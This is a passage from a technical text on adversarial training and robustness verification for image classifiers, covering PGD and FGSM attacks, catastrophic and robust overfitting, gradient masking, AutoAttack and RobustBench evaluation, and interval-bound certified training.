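Here x is an input, y is its correct label, and D is the distribution that produces such pairs. As before, θ stands for the model's parameters and L for its loss. The adversary chooses a change δ from the perturbation set S and adds it to the input. The inner maximisation finds the change that gives the highest loss on each example, E averages these losses over all examples, and the outer minimisation looks for the parameters that make this average lowest. If S contains only δ = 0, this is the ordinary training objective.

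In most experiments the adversary may change every pixel by up to ε, independently of the others. The allowed images form an ℓ∞ ball around the original. A common choice for small colour photographs is ε = 8 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255, or about 3% of the range.

As in ordinary training, the outer average can be low even if the model fails badly on a few examples. If 99 examples have a worst-case loss of 0.1 and one has a loss of 5, the average is only 0.149. Replacing the outer average with a maximum would make training concentrate on the hardest example, which in a large dataset may well be a mislabelled picture.

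In practice, developers average the loss over a finite training set. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) points out that choosing the changes to all the examples together does no more damage than choosing them separately, because changing one example doesn't affect the loss on another. A computer can therefore attack every example in a batch at the same time.

### A classifier that needs no search

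For a linear classifier, the inner maximisation has an exact answer. Suppose the classifier multiplies each coordinate of x by a weight, adds up the results to get a score w·x, and answers +1 if the score is positive and −1 if it is negative. Its margin on an example is y(w·x), which is positive when the answer is right. If the adversary can move each coordinate by at most ε, then coordinate j can lower the margin by at most ε|w<sub>j</sub>|. The adversary achieves this by moving the coordinate in the direction that hurts, so the worst margin is

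y(w·x) − ε Σ |w<sub>j</sub>|.

This is the same correction as in the robust counterpart for PILOT4, where the adversary also pushed every error to its limit.

With w = (2, −1), x = (0.6, 0.4), y = +1 and ε = 0.1, the ordinary margin is 1.2 − 0.4 = 0.8. The absolute values of the weights add up to 3, so the worst margin is 0.8 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.5, which the adversary reaches by moving the input to (0.5, 0.5). This move raises the logistic loss, ln(1 + e<sup>−margin</sup>), from 0.371 to 0.474.

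The trainer now updates the weights as though (0.5, 0.5) were the real input. One gradient step with a step size of 1 changes the weights to about (2.189, −0.811) and lowers the worst-case loss from 0.474 to 0.407. An ordinary step, taken at the original input, lowers it only to 0.418. The ordinary step increases the sum of the absolute weights to 3.06, which lets the adversary raise the loss more with a perturbation of the same size, while the adversarial step leaves the sum at 3.

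The correction grows with the number of coordinates. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 coordinates. If every weight has magnitude 0.01, changing each coordinate by 8/255 can lower the margin by 0.96, which is more than the margin in the example above.

### From one step to many

A neural network's loss is not linear in the pixels, but backpropagation, the standard procedure for calculating gradients in a network, gives the slope of the loss with respect to each pixel. The simplest attack assumes that these slopes stay the same throughout the perturbation set. The worst change is then to shift each pixel by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

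x′ = x + ε · sign(∇<sub>x</sub>L(θ, x, y)).

This is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. It is exact for the linear classifier, and it works well for a network if ε is small enough that the slopes are nearly constant. With a larger ε, a pixel change that raises the loss at first may lower it as the change grows, so one big step can land far from the worst point.

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many small steps and recalculates the slopes after each one. (Despite the name, the attack climbs the loss.) Training with PGD repeats the following loop:

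1. Take a batch of examples and add a random amount between −ε and ε to every pixel.
2. Calculate the slope of the loss with respect to each pixel, and move the pixel by a small amount α in the direction that raises the loss.
3. If a pixel is now more than ε from its original value, move it back to the limit. This is the projection.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.
5. Update the parameters to lower the loss on the altered batch, then start again with a new batch.

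Suppose a pixel has an original value of 100, with ε = 8 and α = 2, and the random start puts it at 105. If raising the pixel's value increases the loss, the first step takes it to 107. The second step would take it to 109, but the projection brings it back to 108. If the slope has reversed by the third step, perhaps because other pixels have changed, the pixel moves down to 106.

For colour photographs, Madry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2 with a limit of 8. They used only one random start each time a picture came up in training, because the picture would get a new one the next time. Trainers usually stop the inner search well before it converges, because it takes a lot of computation. Seidman, Fazlyab and colleagues (2020) explain in *Robust Deep Learning as Optimal Control* that every inner step needs its own backpropagation through the network. Seven steps plus the parameter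 update take eight backpropagations, where ordinary training takes one.

### What Danskin's theorem allows

Step 5 holds the altered pictures fixed while it changes the parameters, even though the most damaging change to a picture depends on the parameters and may be different after the update. Danskin's theorem, from 1967, gives conditions under which this is correct. Here g(θ, δ) is the loss on one example, and φ(θ) is its largest value over δ. If a single perturbation δ* attains that largest value, the gradient of φ is the gradient of g with respect to θ, calculated at δ*. The trainer can ignore how δ* shifts as θ changes because δ* was already the adversary's best choice, so a tiny adjustment to it adds almost nothing to the loss.

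The theorem requires S to be closed and bounded, as it is under the usual pixel limits. The gradient of g with respect to θ must also exist everywhere and vary continuously, and the trainer must have the true maximiser. These conditions are easy to meet for the linear classifier. The 2019 paper *Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data* applies the theorem to convex losses of this kind and shows that training at the worst-case points is a descent method for the robust loss.

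Networks break the last two conditions. Many use the ReLU function, which has a kink at zero, and PGD usually finds a local maximum that may not be the global one. Madry and colleagues argue that training will almost never land exactly on a kink. They add that a local maximum is the global maximum of some smaller set around it, so the update at least makes progress against an adversary confined to that set, which is a much weaker guarantee than the original one. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) concedes that the theorem "does not strictly apply" and relies on the method's good results in practice.

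Even a perfect inner search leaves another problem, because several perturbations may tie for the worst. Madry and colleagues claimed in a corollary that the gradient at any one of them gives a direction that lowers the robust loss. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) refutes this with a counterexample.

Suppose a model has two parameters, and two perturbations tie for the highest loss. The gradient of the loss is (3, 1) under the first perturbation and (−2, 1) under the second. If training uses only the first gradient and moves the parameters by (−3s, −s) for some small s, the first loss falls by 10s but the second rises by 5s, so the worst-case loss rises however small s is. Moving by (0, −s) would have lowered both losses. In the original proof, the worst-case loss is shown to rise when the parameters move along the gradient,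 and is then assumed to fall when they move the opposite way. That inference fails at a tie, where the worst-case loss can rise in both directions.

*Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) explains that the remedy is to combine the gradients at all the tied perturbations. In the example, 40% of the first gradient plus 60% of the second is (0, 1), and a step in the opposite direction lowers both losses. Latorre and colleagues found that their version of this gave better directions than PGD and made robustness rise faster early in training. But ordinary PGD training still did better on networks that combine ReLU with batch normalisation, a common way of rescaling the signals between layers. They say that current theory cannot explain why. The flaw in the theory, though real, does not seem to be what limits adversarial training in practice.

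### The 2017 experiments

Because they had little theory to rely on, Madry and colleagues tested whether PGD solves the inner problem. They used MNIST, which contains small pictures of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs in ten classes. For several test images, they started PGD from 100,000 random points in the perturbation set and ran it until the loss stopped rising. The runs ended about as far apart as randomly chosen points, but their final losses were similar, with no extreme outliers. A single run therefore seemed to reach nearly as high a loss as the best of 100,000.

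They conjectured that a network that resists PGD will resist any gradient-based attack, but acknowledged that the experiment only partly supports this. Gradient searches could all miss an isolated point with a much higher loss, and later attackers did find weaknesses in many other defences that an inner search had missed.

Robust networks also had to be larger. On MNIST, the researchers began with a tiny network and kept doubling its size. The smallest networks could learn to classify digits in ordinary training, but under PGD training they predicted the same digit for every image. This is probably because an ordinary classifier only needs a boundary that separates the training points, while a robust one needs a boundary that also stays out of the box around each point, which may have to be much more complicated.

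On CIFAR-10, making the network ten times wider mainly improved accuracy on unaltered images, which rose from 79.4% to 87.3%. Accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack rose only from 43.7% to 45.8%. In *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found a related effect when they reused trained networks for new tasks. As the networks became wider, performance on the new tasks kept improving for robust networks but levelled off or fell for ordinary ones.

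The best MNIST network had 98.8% clean accuracy. With ε = 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, it kept 89.3% accuracy against the strongest attack tested, which used 100 steps and 20 random starts. That was a remarkable result in 2017, but MNIST is an unusually easy case. The researchers found that the network's first layer used only 3 of its 32 filters, and that these mostly cut off pixel values below a threshold, so small changes to a dark pixel had no effect. This method suits digits that are nearly black and white, but it would destroy much of the information in a photograph. Oddly, when the researchers built such features into a network by hand and trained it normally, PGD fooled it on every test picture.

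The results on CIFAR-10 were weaker. The table gives the accuracy of the wide network after three kinds of training, with ε = 8.

| Training | Unaltered pictures | One-step attack | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| One-step (FGSM) | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

Training on projected gradient descent (PGD) attacks raised a network's accuracy under attack from near zero to nearly 50%. A network trained on one-step attacks was highly accurate against those attacks but had zero accuracy against PGD.

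### Why min-max problems are awkward

Ordinary training also deals with non-convex functions, and it usually works. A worst-case objective has the extra difficulty that "a global minimax need not be a local minimax", as Hans Witsenhausen warned for control problems in 1968. Rawlings and Mannini (2025), who quote this warning in *Optimal feedback solutions to the disturbance attenuation regulator*, say that control theorists gave the problem too little weight for decades, and that Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan rediscovered it for machine learning in 2020.

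In ordinary minimisation, the best point overall is also the best point in its own neighbourhood, so a method that makes small improvements until it can find no more may stop at a poor solution but will never leave the best one. With an adversary, the same method may leave the best solution. Suppose a model has one parameter θ, and the loss has two separate peaks over the perturbation set, with heights 1 + θ and 1 − θ. The best choice is θ = 0, where the worst loss is 1. But if the inner search has climbed the first peak, the measured loss falls as θ falls, so training lowers θ and moves away from the optimum.

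If the search finds the second peak on the next round, the trainer moves θ back, and θ hovers around 0. If the search keeps climbing the first peak, the trainer continues until θ = −1, where the measured loss is 0 but the true worst-case loss has doubled to 2. Random starts help because some of them will probably land near the other peak.

### Catastrophic overfitting

One-step training can fail in much the same way. At some point in training, accuracy against multi-step attacks collapses to nearly zero, although the network still resists the one-step attack it trains on. Researchers call this catastrophic overfitting. The one-step network in the table above shows the typical signs, including better accuracy on attacked pictures than on unaltered ones. Madry and colleagues explained that a one-step attack produces such a narrow range of changes that the network can learn to recognise them.

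Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, trained a standard network on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM and tested it with a ten-step PGD attack after every epoch (one full pass through the training data). The collapse took a single epoch, in which accuracy under the attack fell from 45% to 0.5%. Pan then repeated the training and saved the network every 100 batches. Between two of these checkpoints, accuracy under PGD fell from 44% to 11% while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%.

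Over the same 100 batches, the similarity between the directions of the one-step and PGD attacks fell from 0.82 to 0, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The inner maximisation had stopped working. Training still altered every picture, but the changes were now harmless, so the model was in effect training on clean data. A weak test would not have revealed this, because accuracy against a three-step attack rose to 86%.

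Pan also asked why training does not recover from a collapse. He gradually moved the weights from a robust version of the network to a collapsed one. Along the way, the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its starting level, while accuracy under PGD fell by 69% to 77% of its starting value. Because the training loss differs so little between the two versions, minimizing it puts almost no pressure on the weights to return to the robust one.

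Other researchers describe the cause differently. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, a hidden pattern that triggers a particular response from a model, with the one-step perturbation as the trigger. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that a collapsed network has almost entirely lost the features that several classes share. These accounts may well be compatible, since they concern different aspects of the collapse.

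The most common remedy is to make the one-step attack less predictable. *SORA* (2026) reviews the options and credits Wong and colleagues with showing in 2020 that a random start can prevent the collapse. Later methods use larger random noise, adjust the step size during training, or penalize examples that behave abnormally. None of these fully solves the problem. In *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026), the random-start method averaged 43.1% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, with a standard deviation of 5.3 points over only three runs. The standard deviation was 25 points for ELLE, a method that encourages the loss to be locally linear.

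Pan's own remedy uses a running average of the weights, which many trainers already keep. In his experiments, the average stayed robust for some time after the current weights had collapsed. He therefore tests the network after every epoch and replaces the weights with the average if accuracy under PGD is more than 8 points below its best so far. He applied this to a stronger one-step method that penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and attacked pictures. Two of four runs collapsed without the reset, while none of the four runs with it did, and their mean robust accuracy was 50.45%.

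The result is sensitive to when the reset triggers. On one run, a threshold of 8 points led to a final robust accuracy of 50.6%, but a threshold of 10 points triggered the reset one epoch later, when the average was already damaged, and the run ended at 7.9%. The reset does not save plain FGSM training, because the average is damaged there too. Four successful runs are weak evidence of reliability, since Pan calculates that they are consistent with a true collapse rate as high as 53%. He also reports one collapse that the validation test missed.

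### Robust overfitting

Training with a multi-step attack mostly avoids the sudden collapse, but it has a slower problem in which the loss on attacked training images keeps falling while the error on attacked test images starts to rise. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) named this robust overfitting in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* and found it on four image datasets, including ImageNet, and under two kinds of perturbation set.

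Robust overfitting is closely tied to the learning rate, which sets the size of the parameter updates and is usually cut sharply once or twice during a run. According to the survey *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World* (2023), the robust test error in one CIFAR-10 experiment fell to 43.2% shortly after the first cut, then rose from there. None of the other schedules that Rice and colleagues tried reached a lower error.

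The remedy is to stop training early. The trainer sets aside some examples, attacks them regularly during training, and keeps the version of the network that does best on them under attack. Rice and colleagues report that this reduced the robust test error from 31.1% to 28.4% for a CIFAR-10 network trained against changes with a Euclidean length of at most 128/255. They also found that early stopping alone could match the gains of almost all recent improvements to adversarial training. Some of those improvements may have looked good mainly because researchers compared them with a baseline that had trained for too long.

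Rice and colleagues tried several other remedies, including data augmentation and penalties on large weights, and found that none on its own was significantly better than early stopping. In a more recent benchmark by Pan and Yao, averaging the weights raised the robust accuracy of PGD training on CIFAR-10 from 44.3% to 50.5%, though clean accuracy fell by 3 points. This gain came on top of a form of early stopping, because Pan and Yao select the best checkpoint for every method.

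The cause of robust overfitting is less clear. Stutz (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, found that networks whose robust loss changes little when their weights are perturbed also tend to be more robust on new images. Methods that encourage this flatness improve robustness, which might partly explain why weight averaging works.

Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023) question the standard objective in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*. In that objective, the adversary maximises the same loss that the trainer minimises. But the loss is only a proxy for mistakes, and a higher loss doesn't always mean a wrong answer. Suppose one perturbation leaves a three-way classifier with probabilities of 40% for the right class and 30% for each of the others. The answer is still correct, and the loss is −ln 0.40 = 0.92. Another perturbation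 gives the right class 45% and one wrong class 55%. The answer is now wrong, but the loss is only 0.80. An adversary that maximises the loss picks the first perturbation, so the model isn't trained on the one that causes a mistake.

### Making the procedure cheaper

Pan and Yao's benchmark fairly compares methods that need little compute with methods that need a lot, because every method uses the same network, training schedule and data. The table shows some of the more than twenty methods they tested. They measured robust accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard suite of four strong attacks, with ε = 8/255, and averaged it over three runs. CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

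| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Training time, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 44.3% | 21.4% | 6,954 s |
| PGD, averaged weights | 50.5% | 26.9% | 7,027 s |
| FGSM | 37.3% | 16.6% | 1,996 s |
| FGSM, random start | 43.1% | 21.4% | 1,902 s |
| FGSM-RS-CS | 48.6% | 26.2% | 1,824 s |
| GradAlign | 48.0% | 25.4% | 5,612 s |
| NuAT | 50.1% | 14.4% | 2,937 s |
| LIET | 50.0% | 26.6% | 2,605 s |

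The one-step methods also use averaged weights, so the second row is the right comparison. LIET, which removes information about the label during training, comes within half a point of PGD on both datasets in a little over a third of the time. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder dataset with 200 classes, LIET reaches 19.9% against PGD's 19.8%. Plain FGSM has 37.3% rather than near zero, presumably because the benchmark keeps the best checkpoint, which would come from before the collapse.

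A method that does well on one dataset may do poorly on another. NuAT, which penalises differences between the outputs on clean and attacked pictures, is the best one-step method on CIFAR-10 but the worst in the table on CIFAR-100. GradAlign, which keeps the gradients at neighbouring points similar, takes nearly as much compute as PGD, and more on Tiny-ImageNet. Pan's method with the weight reset reached 27.15% on CIFAR-100, slightly above PGD with averaged weights, with roughly half the compute, but Pan had to retune its penalty strengths for each dataset.

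Another approach keeps several inner steps but reduces the computation each one needs. The perturbation enters a network only at the first layer, so a trainer can backpropagate through the whole network once, hold fixed the part of the gradient that comes from the later layers, and update the perturbation several times by recalculating only the first layer's part. Zhang and colleagues proposed this method in 2019 and called it YOPO ("You Only Propagate Once"). They treated the network's layers as moments in time, which made training a control problem with an adversary, related to H-infinity control.

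Seidman and colleagues proved that the method converges and derived an error bound that shows how far a trainer can reduce computation. Part of the error shrinks as the total number of updates grows. Another part grows with (n − 1)², where n is the number of updates that reuse the frozen gradient from each full backpropagation, because that gradient becomes out of date. Too many of these updates can therefore make the result worse, which they also found in experiments. However, the proof assumes smooth activation functions, which excludes ReLU, and a loss with a single well-behaved peak within each perturbation set, whereas Madry and colleagues had found many separate peaks.

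For large pretrained models, memory can be as much of a problem as time. A popular way to save it is LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices instead. But LoRA tends to lose robustness in adversarial training. Wang, Ding and Wang (2026), in *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, propose updating a small share of the original weights. They first train adversarially for one epoch and record how large the gradient is for each weight. Then they select the top 5% within the main layers and freeze everything else. On CIFAR-10, with a vision transformer of 85 million parameters, they compared the method, called SAFT, with LoRA and with training all the weights:

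| Method | Weights trained | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Peak memory | Time, 40 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 85.2 million | 85.0% | 41.2% | 6.55 GiB | 4.9 h |
| LoRA | 4.7 million | 79.5% | 38.6% | 6.13 GiB | 7.1 h |
| SAFT | 3.1 million | 82.6% | 41.6% | 5.58 GiB | 4.8 h |

SAFT matches full training on robust accuracy while changing fewer than 4% of the weights. It reduces peak memory by only 15%, because most of that memory holds the network's intermediate results rather than its weights. It doesn't make training faster, because it still has to run the same attack and calculate the full gradient.

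Robust accuracy depends heavily on which weights are selected. When Wang and colleagues selected 5% of the weights using gradients on clean images, accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack was 25.4%, compared with 44.4% when they used adversarial gradients. Setting the most important 5% to zero in a fully trained robust network reduced its accuracy under the attack from 43.6% to 3.7%, while zeroing a random 5% reduced it only to 39.5%. Zeroing the most important weights also reduced accuracy on clean images to 29.8%, so they clearly matter for more than robustness. SAFT did less well on the two other transformers in the comparison, with robust accuracy 2 to 3 points below that of full training.

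## Testing and proving worst-case robustness

If an attack fails to fool a network on some picture, either no damaging change exists or the attack missed it. A single inequality describes the situation. For one example with perturbation set S,

loss at the change an attack finds ≤ largest loss anywhere in S ≤ bound from a proof.

An attack evaluates the loss at one particular point of S, so the true maximum can't be lower than what it finds. A proof starts from a region that contains every output the network could produce, and usually some it could not, so the true maximum can't be higher than its bound. Adversarial training lowers the left-hand side and certified training lowers the right-hand side. For accuracy, the order is reversed:

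certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack.

The upper and lower bounds on robust accuracy can be close together or far apart. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) tested two networks with the same seven-layer design on CIFAR-10, allowing changes of up to 8/255 per pixel. The network trained to make its robustness provable classified 36.7% of images correctly under attack and 35.8% provably correctly, so its true robust accuracy is known to within one percentage point. The adversarially trained network classified 42.0% correctly under attack, but a verifier could prove almost nothing about it, so its true robust accuracy could be 42% or much less.

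In principle, a *complete* verifier can find the exact answer by computing the smallest lead that the correct class has over any other class within S. The network is robust on that example if this lead is positive. But the problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, and the running time of known methods can grow exponentially with network size, so for large networks researchers have to rely on the two bounds in the inequality.

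Even a strong attack can miss an adversarial example. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) attacked a picture of a handwritten eight with 200 steps of projected gradient descent (PGD) from each of ten random starting points. The network still classified it as an eight, but an exhaustive search of the same perturbation set found a version that the network classified as a two. Passing every known attack is therefore evidence of robustness, especially when the attacks are strong and varied, but one better attack can overturn it.

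### Gradient masking

PGD follows the slope of the loss, so it can fail on a network whose slope is useless. Suppose a classifier gives three classes the scores 10, 7 and 4, and the first class is right. The slope of the usual loss with respect to a pixel is a sum weighted by the probabilities of the wrong classes. Those probabilities total about 5%, which is enough for PGD to use. If all the scores are multiplied by 100, the classifier still gives the same answer to every picture, so it is exactly as easy to fool. But the wrong classes now have a total probability of around 10<sup>−130</sup>, which the computer rounds to zero, so the slope is also zero and PGD never leaves its starting point.

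Researchers call this gradient masking. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found that it explained most of the new defences of the time. They took nine papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, that claimed robustness against attackers with full knowledge of the model but offered no proof. Seven relied on masked gradients, which came in three kinds, and each kind needed a different attack:

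- Some defences process the picture with a step that has no useful slope, such as rounding. The attacker runs the step normally but pretends, when calculating the slope, that it leaves the picture unchanged. The resulting slope is slightly wrong but good enough over many iterations.
- Some defences change the picture or the network at random on each run, so one calculation gives a misleading slope. The attacker averages the slope over many random draws.
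- Some defences feed the picture through a long loop of calculations, which makes the slope vanish or explode. The attacker rewrites the problem in terms of other variables, so that the slope no longer has to pass through the loop.

These attacks stayed within each paper's own perturbation set and cut the accuracy of six of the seven defences to between 0% and 9%. The seventh kept 55% accuracy on the easy MNIST digits. The two papers that did not rely on masking both used forms of adversarial training. Madry and colleagues' network kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, in line with their claim.

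Athalye and colleagues also listed warning signs. Something is wrong if a one-step attack does better than a multi-step one, or if an attacker who can only query the model does better than one who knows its parameters. Random guessing shouldn't find damaging changes that a gradient attack has missed. A larger perturbation set should make the attack succeed more often, and with no limit the attack should succeed every time, since the attacker can replace the picture with a different one.

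The problem persisted after the warning. Wong (2022) reports in the lecture notes *Robust Learning* that Tramèr and colleagues broke another 13 published defences in 2020. Many of the papers proposing these defences had included attacks designed for their own defence, but the attacks were not good enough. According to Wong, an attack used in training only has to be strong enough to avoid catastrophic overfitting, while an attack used for evaluation has to be very strong.

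### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Researchers who test their own defences have little incentive to tune the attack well. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduces AutoAttack, a suite of four attacks that leaves them no settings to adjust. The attacks run in turn, each on the images that survived the earlier ones, and an image counts as robust only if all four fail.

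Two of the attacks are versions of PGD that choose their own step size. They start with steps of 2ε, which is wide enough to cross the whole perturbation set. At fixed checkpoints they halve the step if fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss, or if the search has stopped finding better points, and then continue from the best point so far. One version uses the ordinary loss. The other uses a loss that is immune to the scaling trick above:

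−(score of the right class − best other score) / (highest score − third-highest score).

For scores of 10, 7 and 4, this is −3/6 = −0.5, and multiplying all the scores by 100 leaves it unchanged. The third attack looks for the smallest change to the input that alters the model's answer. The fourth, Square Attack, queries the model up to 5,000 times without using gradients, which makes it a useful check for gradient masking.

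Croce and Hein ran the AutoAttack suite on more than 50 models from 35 papers. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the paper had reported in all but two cases, and for 13 models the difference was more than ten percentage points. They presented AutoAttack as a minimum test for any new defence, not as the best possible attack.

*RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, turned this minimum into a public leaderboard, with fixed perturbation sets so that results would be comparable. For the small images in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, an attacker may change each pixel by up to 8/255, or make any change with a Euclidean length of at most 0.5. For ImageNet, the limit is 4/255 per pixel. The organisers run the evaluation themselves. They exclude models whose gradients with respect to the input are generally zero, that behave randomly, or that solve an optimisation problem each time they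 classify an image, because these properties often make standard attacks fail without making the model more robust.

Even within these rules, AutoAttack can overestimate robustness. It gave one model a robust accuracy of 18.5%, but Square Attack had lowered the figure by more than 10% after the three attacks that use slopes had finished, a sign that the estimate might still be too high. When the organisers reran Square Attack with 30 random starts instead of one, accuracy fell to 7.4%. The leaderboard therefore also shows the lowest robust accuracy reported under any attack, and the software displays a warning when it detects signs that its estimate may be unreliable.

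In July 2026, Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, surveyed the 186 adversarially trained models on the leaderboard. These were the best in each category by robust accuracy:

| Pictures | Perturbation set | Network | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per pixel | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-10 | Euclidean length 0.5 | WideResNet-70-16 | 95.51% | 87.28% |
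| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 per pixel | WideResNet-70-16 | 75.13% | 44.78% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 per pixel | Swin-L | 78.80% | 62.12% |

All four come from the same 2024 paper by Amini and colleagues, who modified robust networks after training with a method called MeanSparse. No model on the leaderboard was more recent than 2024, so progress has either slowed or shifted away from this benchmark. The 75.28% is much higher than the 45.8% that Madry and colleagues reported for CIFAR-10 in 2017, and it was measured with a tougher test. All these figures are upper limits, and a new attack can only lower them.

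### Pushing an interval through a network

To get a bound from the other side, a verifier has to account for every picture in the set at once. The method that takes the least computation is interval bound propagation (IBP). It replaces each number in the network with a range that is certain to contain it, working out the ranges one layer at a time.

Take a network with a single input x and two neurons:

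- h₁ = ReLU(2x + 0.5)
- h₂ = ReLU(2x)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The network's score is h₁ − h₂, and the answer is right if the score is positive. Suppose x is 0.5 and the adversary can move it by up to 0.1, so x lies between 0.4 and 0.6. Then h₁ lies between 1.3 and 1.7, and h₂ between 0.8 and 1.2. The score is therefore at least 1.3 − 1.2 = 0.1, so the answer is right for every permitted x.

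If the adversary can move x by up to 0.2, the range for h₁ becomes 1.1 to 1.9 and the range for h₂ becomes 0.6 to 1.4. The lower bound on the score is then 1.1 − 1.4 = −0.3, so the proof fails even though the network is safe. For any positive x, the score is (2x + 0.5) − 2x = 0.5. The bound is too low because it combines the lowest h₁, which needs x = 0.3, with the highest h₂, which needs x = 0.7, and x can't be both. Interval arithmetic computes a separate range for each neuron and does not account for how the neurons vary together.

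When a layer multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights, the centres of the ranges are multiplied by the weights and the half-widths by the absolute values of the weights, so positive and negative weights never cancel in the half-widths. The excess width accumulates from layer to layer, and for a deep network with ordinary training the final ranges are usually too wide to prove anything.

A tighter method tracks each neuron as a linear function of the input. In the example, it would carry "2x + 0.5" and "2x" forward, subtract one from the other and get exactly 0.5. This is harder when a neuron's input can be either positive or negative, because ReLU bends at zero. Suppose the input to a ReLU lies between −1 and 3. The true output is 0 up to the bend and then rises to 3. A *convex relaxation* lets the output be anywhere in the triangle between this bent line and the straight line that joins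 its two ends. If the input is 0, for example, the relaxation allows outputs of up to 0.75, though the true output is 0. The relaxation is less exact than the real ReLU, but it turns the whole problem into a linear programme like those of robust optimisation, and a computer can find its worst case quickly.

A complete verifier removes the remaining slack by a method called branch and bound. It splits the problem in two at an uncertain neuron, whose input is negative in one half and positive in the other, so the neuron is exactly linear within each half. If the relaxation proves the answer right in one half, the verifier discards that half. Otherwise, it splits that half again at another neuron. Fifty uncertain neurons could produce 2<sup>50</sup> cases, about a quadrillion, so researchers set a time limit and count a picture as uncertified if the verifier doesn't finish in time. De Palma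 (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, allowed 600 seconds per picture.

### Training a network to be provable

How loose interval bounds are depends on the weights, so training can tighten them. If we replace the two weights of 2 in the example with a positive number w, the score is still 0.5 for any positive x. But if the adversary can move x by ε, the interval bound on the score is 0.5 − 2wε. With ε = 0.2, the bound is −0.3 for w = 2 and +0.3 for w = 0.5. Both networks give the same outputs on these inputs, but interval arithmetic can certify only the second. Training the network to raise the bound will shrink w.

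Gowal and colleagues used this interval calculation in training. For each training picture, they calculated the lowest score the right class could have and the highest score each wrong class could have, then fed these scores into the usual loss. They had to start with ε = 0 and raise it slowly, and they kept half the weight on the ordinary loss to maintain accuracy on unaltered pictures. The interval calculation adds about two passes through the network. On a small MNIST network, an epoch took 3.5 seconds, compared with 8.5 for seven-step PGD training and 1.5 for ordinary training.

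After training, the crude bounds from interval arithmetic were surprisingly good. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, interval arithmetic alone proved that no attack could push the error rate above 68.44%, and a slow solver that searched for the exact answer could lower that bound only to 67.96%. At 2/255 the solver helped more, lowering the bound from 55.88% to 49.98%.

Training with tighter relaxations generally produces worse networks than training with looser ones. The usual explanation is that tighter bounds change less smoothly as the weights change, which makes them harder to optimise. However, networks trained purely with intervals have trouble fitting the data because their ranges are so small and uniform. In a benchmark that Melis and colleagues cite, pure interval training for perturbations of up to 8/255 reached only 48.5% accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures.

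Most recent methods therefore train on a mixture of the two ends of the inequality:

(1 − α) × loss under attack + α × interval bound.

With α = 0 this is adversarial training, and with α = 1 it is interval training. The mixture is not a valid bound, so a branch-and-bound verifier has to certify the network afterwards. On TinyImageNet, Melis and colleagues found that lowering α from 0.05 to 0.0005 steadily improved accuracy on clean and attacked images. Certified accuracy improved at first, then dropped sharply once the intervals had too little influence.

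Their own method, AD-CERT, changes the attack half of the mixture. It trains the network to give attacked pictures the same class probabilities that an adversarially trained "teacher" network gives the clean ones. The table compares teachers with the networks that learned from them, and each pair shares a design and a perturbation set.

| Pictures and limit per pixel | Network | Clean | AutoAttack | Certified |
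|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | Teacher | 99.4% | 93.8% | about 0% |
| | AD-CERT | 98.9% | 94.6% | 94.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Teacher | 88.7% | 72.4% | about 0% |
| | AD-CERT | 79.2% | 68.4% | 65.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Teacher | 73.6% | 42.0% | about 0% |
| | AD-CERT | 53.7% | 36.7% | 35.8% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Teacher | 46.8% | 33.2% | about 0% |
| | AD-CERT | 40.1% | 31.1% | 28.2% |

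The evidence for the zeros is weak, because the verifier ran on only ten pictures per teacher and timed out on each after 1,000 seconds. De Palma tried 500 pictures with similar teachers and could certify 1.2% at 2/255 on CIFAR-10 and none at 8/255, but 17.4% on TinyImageNet. So adversarially trained networks can sometimes be certified, at least for very small changes.

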